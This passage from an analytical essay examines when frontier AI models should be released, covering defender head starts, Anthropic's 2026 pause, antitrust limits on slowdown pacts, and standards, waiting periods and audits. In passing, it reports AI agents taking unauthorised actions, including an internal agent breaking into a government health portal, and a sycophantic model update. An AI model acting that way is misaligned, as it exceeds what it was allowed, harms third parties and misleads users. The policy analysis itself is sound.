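| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

A better model speeds up both sides, but giving it to both doubles the attacker's lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1, because the defender has more steps and the new model improved most at attacking. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender 1.5 weeks ahead. (This leaves out a second route that the full model includes, in which attackers study a published patch to work out the flaw. That route matters because users take about nine weeks to install a patch.)

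Landolt and colleagues found that giving defenders access first is usually better than releasing the model to everyone or withholding it from everyone. When they varied the probabilities to allow for uncertainty, a head start was best in 80% to 95% of trials for each of four pairs of successive models. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to repair, the best head start was 24 weeks, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than an immediate public release would have. With one flaw, the best head start was typically 12 weeks.

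The direction of this result is more reliable than the number of weeks. Five AI "experts", all running on one OpenAI model, estimated the probabilities from benchmark scores, and nobody has measured them in real attacks.

The model also assumes a developer more public-spirited than most, one that counts defenders' losses in full and weighs them against an assumed cost of delay. In the 24-week case, waiting costs the developer 1.2 units and saves defenders about 3.5. A developer that counted less than about a third of that saving would rather release at once than wait 24 weeks, though it might accept a shorter head start. Landolt and colleagues accept that a developer's own choice may fall short of what is best for society.

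They also leave out rival developers, who could end the head start at any time by releasing an equally good model. In October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a 24-week head start would be only slightly shorter than that gap, and other closed models may be closer. Anthropic's own head start was much shorter than 24 weeks, although Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to prevent attackers from using the dangerous abilities for longer.

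### The pause of November 2026

By late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than those they sold, and many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Mills (2026) reported this for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Staff were debating whether to keep the best models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers said they feared executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

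The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common these fears are. But the sources know the models much better than outsiders do, and they think the product would do harm if it went on sale now.

Withholding a model from customers doesn't remove the danger, as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal too. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. It then gives up sales but keeps pace with its rivals, who can't see what it is doing.

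Six days after that report, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic was holding back in several ways. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers, which screen for attempted misuse, weren't good enough for more capable models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). And it had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while testing that model further. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay.

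The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's planned training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers continue other work during the delay. Lifland thought the estimate slightly too low. He expected a larger effect from another of Anthropic's plans, an experiment in which the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. He predicted that if Anthropic kept doing this, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

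These estimates predict when dangerous models will arrive, but they don't measure how much safer the extra work will make the next model, which is what matters for early release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security. That could reduce harm even if it barely changed the model's release date.

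The pause in general release could cost Anthropic more than the training delay, because it keeps finished products off the market. The pause lasts until Anthropic decides that the classifiers meet its own standard.

### Whether restraint was cheap

Investors didn't seem to think the announcement would hurt Anthropic. Nolan reported that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. If the company was still worth about $1.5 trillion, the rise added roughly $100 billion to its value, about as much as Alphabet lost after Bard's mistake in an advertisement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have liked something else in the essay, or taken it as a sign that the next model would be powerful.

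A developer loses much less money by holding back if it has a long lead. With a three-month lead, it can test for another six weeks and still release first. It loses six weeks of sales, but none of A, the later profit from having been ahead. With a one-month lead, the same delay would put it second. The limited release of Mythos fits this explanation, because Fable 5 still topped every major benchmark when it came out two months later.

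The November delay was riskier. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may fall behind by much less than six weeks, judging by Lifland's figure of two to three days.

Selling mainly to businesses probably made it easier for Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos. A developer can offer a new model to a few dozen companies and charge them for it, while one that depends on a mass audience has to release to the public to earn much. Businesses also keep paying for older models during a pause. But many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, and Mills notes that developers are under pressure to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which can be cheaper. Business customers make a short delay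 easier to afford, but a long one could be very expensive.

Some developers have held back without being in that position. Anthropic had no customers to rely on for revenue when it withheld Claude in 2022. OpenAI, which earns about half its revenue from consumers, told the Associated Press that it had also paused training of its most advanced models (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after its models took unauthorised actions. A pause is easier to justify to investors after an accident than before one. By September, both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026).

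Amodei argues that restraint can also benefit a developer, and calls this a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media can have a similar effect. In the repeated game, these benefits raise h, what each developer earns while all wait, which makes waiting easier to sustain.

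He accepts that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. Anthropic's example encourages others to adopt better practices, but its progress also encourages them to build dangerous systems faster, and he thinks even its own practices are far from adequate. He also says that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. According to the Associated Press report, warnings about AI also helped both companies present themselves as cautious leaders shortly before they sought money from the stock market.

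A race to the top works best for safety practices that job candidates and customers can see, such as a published policy. They can't tell whether a company tested its model for three weeks or nine.

### Whether rivals may agree to wait

The mechanism that could keep AI developers waiting also keeps cartels together. American antitrust law forbids many agreements between rivals to supply less or improve their products more slowly. A firm may legally decide on its own to wait, even if it expects others to do the same, but the legal risk grows when firms discuss waiting with each other.

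On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs argue that the exchange was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They say it is illegal for rivals to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

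*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies heavily on the companies' public statements. Amodei wrote that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver from the government, while Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. A court will have to decide whether these statements amount to an agreement or show only that several executives held the same opinion.

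Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the exemption request "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that developers can hold safety talks without an exemption.

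The suspicion is reasonable. In the earlier example of two racing firms, waiting could leave society better or worse off, depending on how much damage an unsafe product would do. The firms earned more by waiting in both cases, so a regulator cannot tell from their enthusiasm for a pact whether it would benefit the public.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller, a lawyer, finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

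Competition law probably leaves developers more room to share safety information than to agree to delay releases, although they need it more for delays. Telling a rival about a new way to get around safeguards helps customers and hardly restricts competition, while agreeing not to release before a set date restricts it directly. Checking that nobody has cheated is harder still, because each developer would have to show its rivals, or someone they all trust, what it is training and when it plans to launch. Competition authorities usually discourage rivals from exchanging this information, but without it a developer can break the agreement unnoticed.

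## Standards, waiting periods and audits before release

When developers agree among themselves to delay release, each has to trust the others, and a court may treat the agreement as a cartel. A law that binds every developer avoids both problems. It could set a minimum standard that products must meet before sale, impose a fixed waiting period, or just require an audit or a report that shows outsiders how the developer tested the product.

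Qi (2026) compares these rules in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* and concludes that standards help while waiting periods backfire. The paper is a preliminary, single-author draft, and some of its claims don't follow from its equations. The model is still useful because firms in it can choose any release date and it is simple enough to correct by hand.

### How a race sets the first release date

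A product in the model gets better with the time t that a firm spends on it:

**quality = 1 − e^(−γt)**

When γ is 1, quality is 0.63 after one period and 0.86 after two, and it never quite reaches 1. Income is proportional to quality, and the interest rate is 10% per period. A firm without a rival waits 2.4 periods and releases at a quality of 0.91, because after that more work adds less to its income than the delay costs.

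Suppose two identical firms compete, and the first to release takes a share k of the market (Qi calls it α). As in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, each firm tries to release slightly before the other. If k is 0.6, they stop moving their release dates earlier at about 0.72 periods, when quality is only 0.51. At that point, 60% of the market with a poor product is worth the same as 40% with a good one, so neither firm gains by releasing earlier.

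| First-mover share (k) | Date of first release | Quality at first release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Qi is wrong to write that both firms release at this early date. The equation that produces the date correctly assumes that the second firm waits until 2.4. When k is 0.6, each firm expects to earn 0.286. If both released at 0.72, they would split the market and earn only 0.238 each, so one of them would do better to wait. The race therefore produces one half-finished product and one good one, and both firms still expect to earn less than the 0.358 each would have earned if both had waited until 2.4.

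### What a minimum standard does

In Qi's example, the harm a product does is the square of how far its quality falls short of 1, so the half-finished product does almost 30 times as much harm as the good one. With a minimum standard, no firm can get ahead by releasing a product worse than the law allows. The best standard in the example is a quality of 0.93, which both firms reach after 2.64 periods.

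A tax equal to the harm, which works much like full liability, has a smaller effect. When k is 0.7, it moves the first release only from 0.38 to 0.78, because a firm that pays for all the harm still gains by being ahead.

Qi also claims that any standard between the quality that firms would choose themselves and the best standard is better than none. That would be true if both firms released at the same time anyway, but not always if the second firm waits. The next table uses Qi's formula for society's benefit, with k at 0.6 and the second firm free to choose its release date.

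| Minimum quality | First product | Second product | Benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

A standard of 0.60 improves the first firm's product and doesn't affect the second's. At 0.64, the second firm gains slightly more from taking half the market now with a product of tolerable quality than from taking 40% later, so both firms release as soon as the law allows. The second product is then worse than it would have been without a standard, and although the first is better, society is worse off than with no standard. No regulator could know the level at which this happens for real assistants, but a weak standard can become a target, and it may speed up a cautious developer as well as slow down a careless one.

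### Why a fixed wait does little

Qi argues that a waiting period meant to allow more time for safety could make a product much worse. Suppose a firm must announce that its product is finished, stop working on it, and release it 0.3 periods later. In Qi's account, firms will announce 0.3 periods earlier so that they can still release at 0.72. They would then stop work at 0.42, when quality is only 0.34.

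This doesn't follow from the equations. The wait delays both firms' income equally and shrinks both payoffs by the same 3%, so the balance between leading and following doesn't change. The first firm still announces at 0.72 with a quality of 0.51 and releases at 1.02, so customers get the same mediocre product 0.3 periods later.

Qi accepts that the result depends on work stopping during the wait, as it does when a drug company submits a medicine for approval. Qi expects the wait to improve quality if firms could keep working, but the equations don't support this either. A firm that can keep working loses nothing by announcing early, so it announces at 0.42, keeps working, and releases at 0.72, as it would have without the rule. In this model, a short fixed wait is useless whether or not work stops, though not dangerous.

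A real waiting period could also do harm by discouraging repairs. If fixing a fault restarts the wait, a developer that finds one in the last week has a reason to leave it in until after the launch. Standards don't have this drawback, because a firm can keep repairing its product until it passes.

The economic model equates quality with safety, so a perfect product does no harm. This assumption causes problems for standards too, because improving an AI model can make it more dangerous. Another six months of work on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, might have made it even better at finding software flaws for attackers to exploit. A standard that measured general ability would approve the most dangerous models first. It has to measure what a model does when someone tries to misuse it, which people who write standards find much harder to define.

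### Adopting slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast a technology should spread through an economy when nobody knows whether it will cause a disaster. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, which is the opposite of Qi's assumption.

In their main example, the chance that a disaster is coming is 20%. If it is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology by then can't give it up. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology in a few sectors first and speed up as confidence grows, reaching all sectors after about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a disaster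 would do more damage and the long-run gains would be so large that a few years' delay would hardly reduce them.

These dates are not a forecast, since Acemoglu and Lensman chose the inputs to illustrate their argument. Their advice about the order of adoption is more useful. Firms that pay for only part of the harm adopt AI too early, and sometimes start with the wrong uses. For example, AI that spreads disinformation may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social network. A single tax on all uses delays adoption without changing the order. A regulator can change the order by allowing the less harmful uses at once and banning the others until the risk looks low enough. For assistants, that might mean letting them draft letters now but keeping them out of power stations for several years.

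### When delay teaches nothing

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning that requires real use. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model will explain how to make a poison, but they can't easily test there what happens to schools when every pupil has an assistant, because that depends on how teachers and pupils respond.

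A small example in the spirit of Gans's model shows why this matters. Suppose two periods have equal weight. An assistant brings society a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each. If everybody uses it in the first period, it is clear by the second whether it is harmful.

| Policy | If society can withdraw the assistant | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
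| Release to everyone now | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, with tests that expose half of harmful assistants | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wait, with tests that expose all of them | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If society learns nothing by waiting, release looks as bad a bet in the second period as in the first, so nobody should release the assistant then either. If the assistant can be withdrawn after release, waiting is better than immediate release only if the tests expose more than three-quarters of harmful assistants. If it can't be withdrawn, immediate release is the worst choice in the table. According to a summary of the Economic Policy paper *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a pause makes sense only if people learn about the harms during it, unless they are very worried about the technology.

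Gans's argument works well against delaying a release with no plan for using the time. It is weaker as an argument for releasing an assistant to everyone, because he assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the proportion of people who adopt the technology. Under that assumption, a trial on 1% of the population has only a 1% chance of exposing a harm, whereas real trials expose common faults far more reliably.

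### Approval in two stages

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes a policy in which a regulator first decides whether a developer may release its product to everyone or only to a limited number of users. If the regulator chooses a limited trial, it reviews the results and then either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

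The size of a trial is a compromise between getting better evidence and exposing fewer people to harm. Suppose an assistant has 100 million potential users and too much expected harm to release without more evidence. A trial with a million users would certainly show whether it is safe enough, and one with 250,000 would have a 50% chance of showing this. Each user in the trial costs society an expected $100, and knowing the answer is worth $100 million. The smaller trial is then better for society, because it is worth $50 million and costs $25 million, while the larger one is worth $100 million and costs the same amount. If each user costs the developer only $50, however, the developer would choose the larger trial.

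Taxes or liability could in principle lead a developer to the right choice, but Guerreiro and colleagues point out that this works only if the developer agrees with the regulator about the danger. Suppose the regulator expects $100 of harm per user, while the developer expects $10 and earns $40 per user. Even if the developer knows it must pay for all the harm, it will release, because it expects to make $30 per user. The regulator could charge a tax in advance and adjust it for the developer's optimism, but it would have to know what the developer believes, and optimists would pretend to be worried in order to pay less. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes, and also when the developer can't afford to pay for a disaster.

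Harm that users don't notice strengthens the case for approval, because it doesn't lower the price they will pay.

The policy looks ideal partly because Guerreiro and colleagues judge it by the regulator's beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the policy imposes the regulator's mistake on everyone. Their model also has only one developer, so it doesn't cover two firms competing to get through the trial first. A trial also doesn't help if the developer can't withdraw the product afterwards, because the regulator then has to decide once whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. This is true of open-weight models, whose developers can run a trial on their own servers but can't undo publication.

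Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented the paper, people often thought it implausible that a firm would limit a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example. But Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos and decided when the trial would end, whereas the two-stage policy would give those decisions to a regulator.

### The rules in force

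The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general standard for the most capable models. Qi treats it as a real example of a minimum quality standard, which is only partly right. For certain high-risk uses, such as hiring, developers must show that a system meets set requirements before selling it. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, have different duties. If they used more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, they must test it with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the largest risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. But the Act sets no score that the model must reach, and no official has to approve its release.

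These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission can enforce them from August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. For OpenAI, 3% of revenue at its September 2026 rate would be $1.5 billion. In the first invented example, a firm gained $110 million by releasing six months early. A firm facing a $1.5 billion fine would give up that gain if it thought there was more than a 7% chance of having to pay the fine.

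The rules for high-risk uses have moved more slowly. Qi notes repeated delays in writing the technical standards these rules depend on, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules. A standard whose requirements developers don't yet know works much like a waiting period of unknown length.

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Its replacement, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety rules, follow them, describe their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. Developers can still write weak rules and follow those. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI earned about every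 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law's main effect is probably to give journalists, customers and courts something to check a developer's conduct against.

The White House has chosen voluntary commitments. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

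China has the strictest procedure of the four. Qi notes that since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before offering a generative AI service.

| Rule | Can it block a release? | Does it impose a wait? | Who learns about the testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Not in advance, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model | No | The Commission |
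| California's SB 53 | No | No | The public, in summary |
| White House accord | No | No | The company's auditors and board |
| China's filing rule | Yes | Until the service passes | The authorities |

So the two American schemes mostly make testing more visible. That could still help developers keep an agreement to test carefully, because an auditor could confirm each developer's testing time without revealing its secrets.

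But an audit's value depends on the auditor and the tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

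Even an honest auditor might have passed OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, because an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own procedures won't find tests that those procedures leave out.

The White House is considering whether to turn the voluntary accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did, the January control standards would matter much more, so companies that expect regulation have a reason to keep the standards easy to meet.

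### Firms that release elsewhere

Developers gain little by moving abroad to escape the EU's AI Act, because it applies to any model on sale in Europe, wherever the developer is based. This weakens a common objection to national rules, that developers will move to a country with laxer ones. A developer can avoid the Act only by staying out of a very large market or entering it late. Google entered late with Bard, which it opened to users in the US and UK in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had raised questions.

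Delaying an assistant's release in Europe protects Europeans from some harms more than others. Europeans who can't use the assistant won't receive bad medical advice from it, but criminals elsewhere can still use it to write malicious code and attack European computers. If a fifth of its criminal users are in Europe, keeping it off the European market prevents at most a fifth of the attacks, and fewer if those users can disguise their location.

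The benefits of testing requirements spread across borders more easily than those of waiting periods. Once a developer has tested a model for Europe and fixed its faults, selling the fixed version everywhere costs almost nothing. If Europe imposes a waiting period, the developer can launch elsewhere first, so users there gain nothing from the delay.

### Rivalry with China

American developers and officials often argue that strict rules at home would give China the lead. In a simple version of this scenario in Qi's model, the Chinese firm does release first, but the American firm loses almost nothing. Suppose that the American firm must reach a quality of 0.93, its Chinese rival has no such rule, and k is 0.6. The American firm can't release before time 2.64. The Chinese firm knows this, so it no longer has to hurry. It waits until 2.4, releases at a quality of 0.91, and earns 0.429. The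 American firm earns 0.285, compared with the 0.286 it would have expected from an unregulated race. The difference is small because an unregulated race would have forced the leader to release so early that it earned no more than the follower.

This depends on the rival being able to choose any date. In Choi and colleagues' model, which has only two dates, an unregulated rival releases early anyway when k is 0.8, because it has no other way to be first. The answer also changes if China has several firms, since they would still race each other. A government may care less about a firm's profit than about which country has the stronger AI for its army and intelligence services. None of these economic models includes that motive.

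The effects of a rule depend on whether it applies to release or to training. A release standard delays a developer's income and what it learns from users, but the developer can keep improving the model and can give it to the government or to organisations that defend computer networks. A limit on training would slow research, and a country that adopted one alone would have more to lose. However, regulating only release doesn't address the dangers of models that developers use internally.

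China's rule requiring an assessment also weakens the claim that its companies face no restrictions, although much of the assessment concerns political content. A model that is good at breaking into computers can still pass. If the Chinese company then publishes the weights, a release standard in America or Europe can do little to keep the model from criminals.
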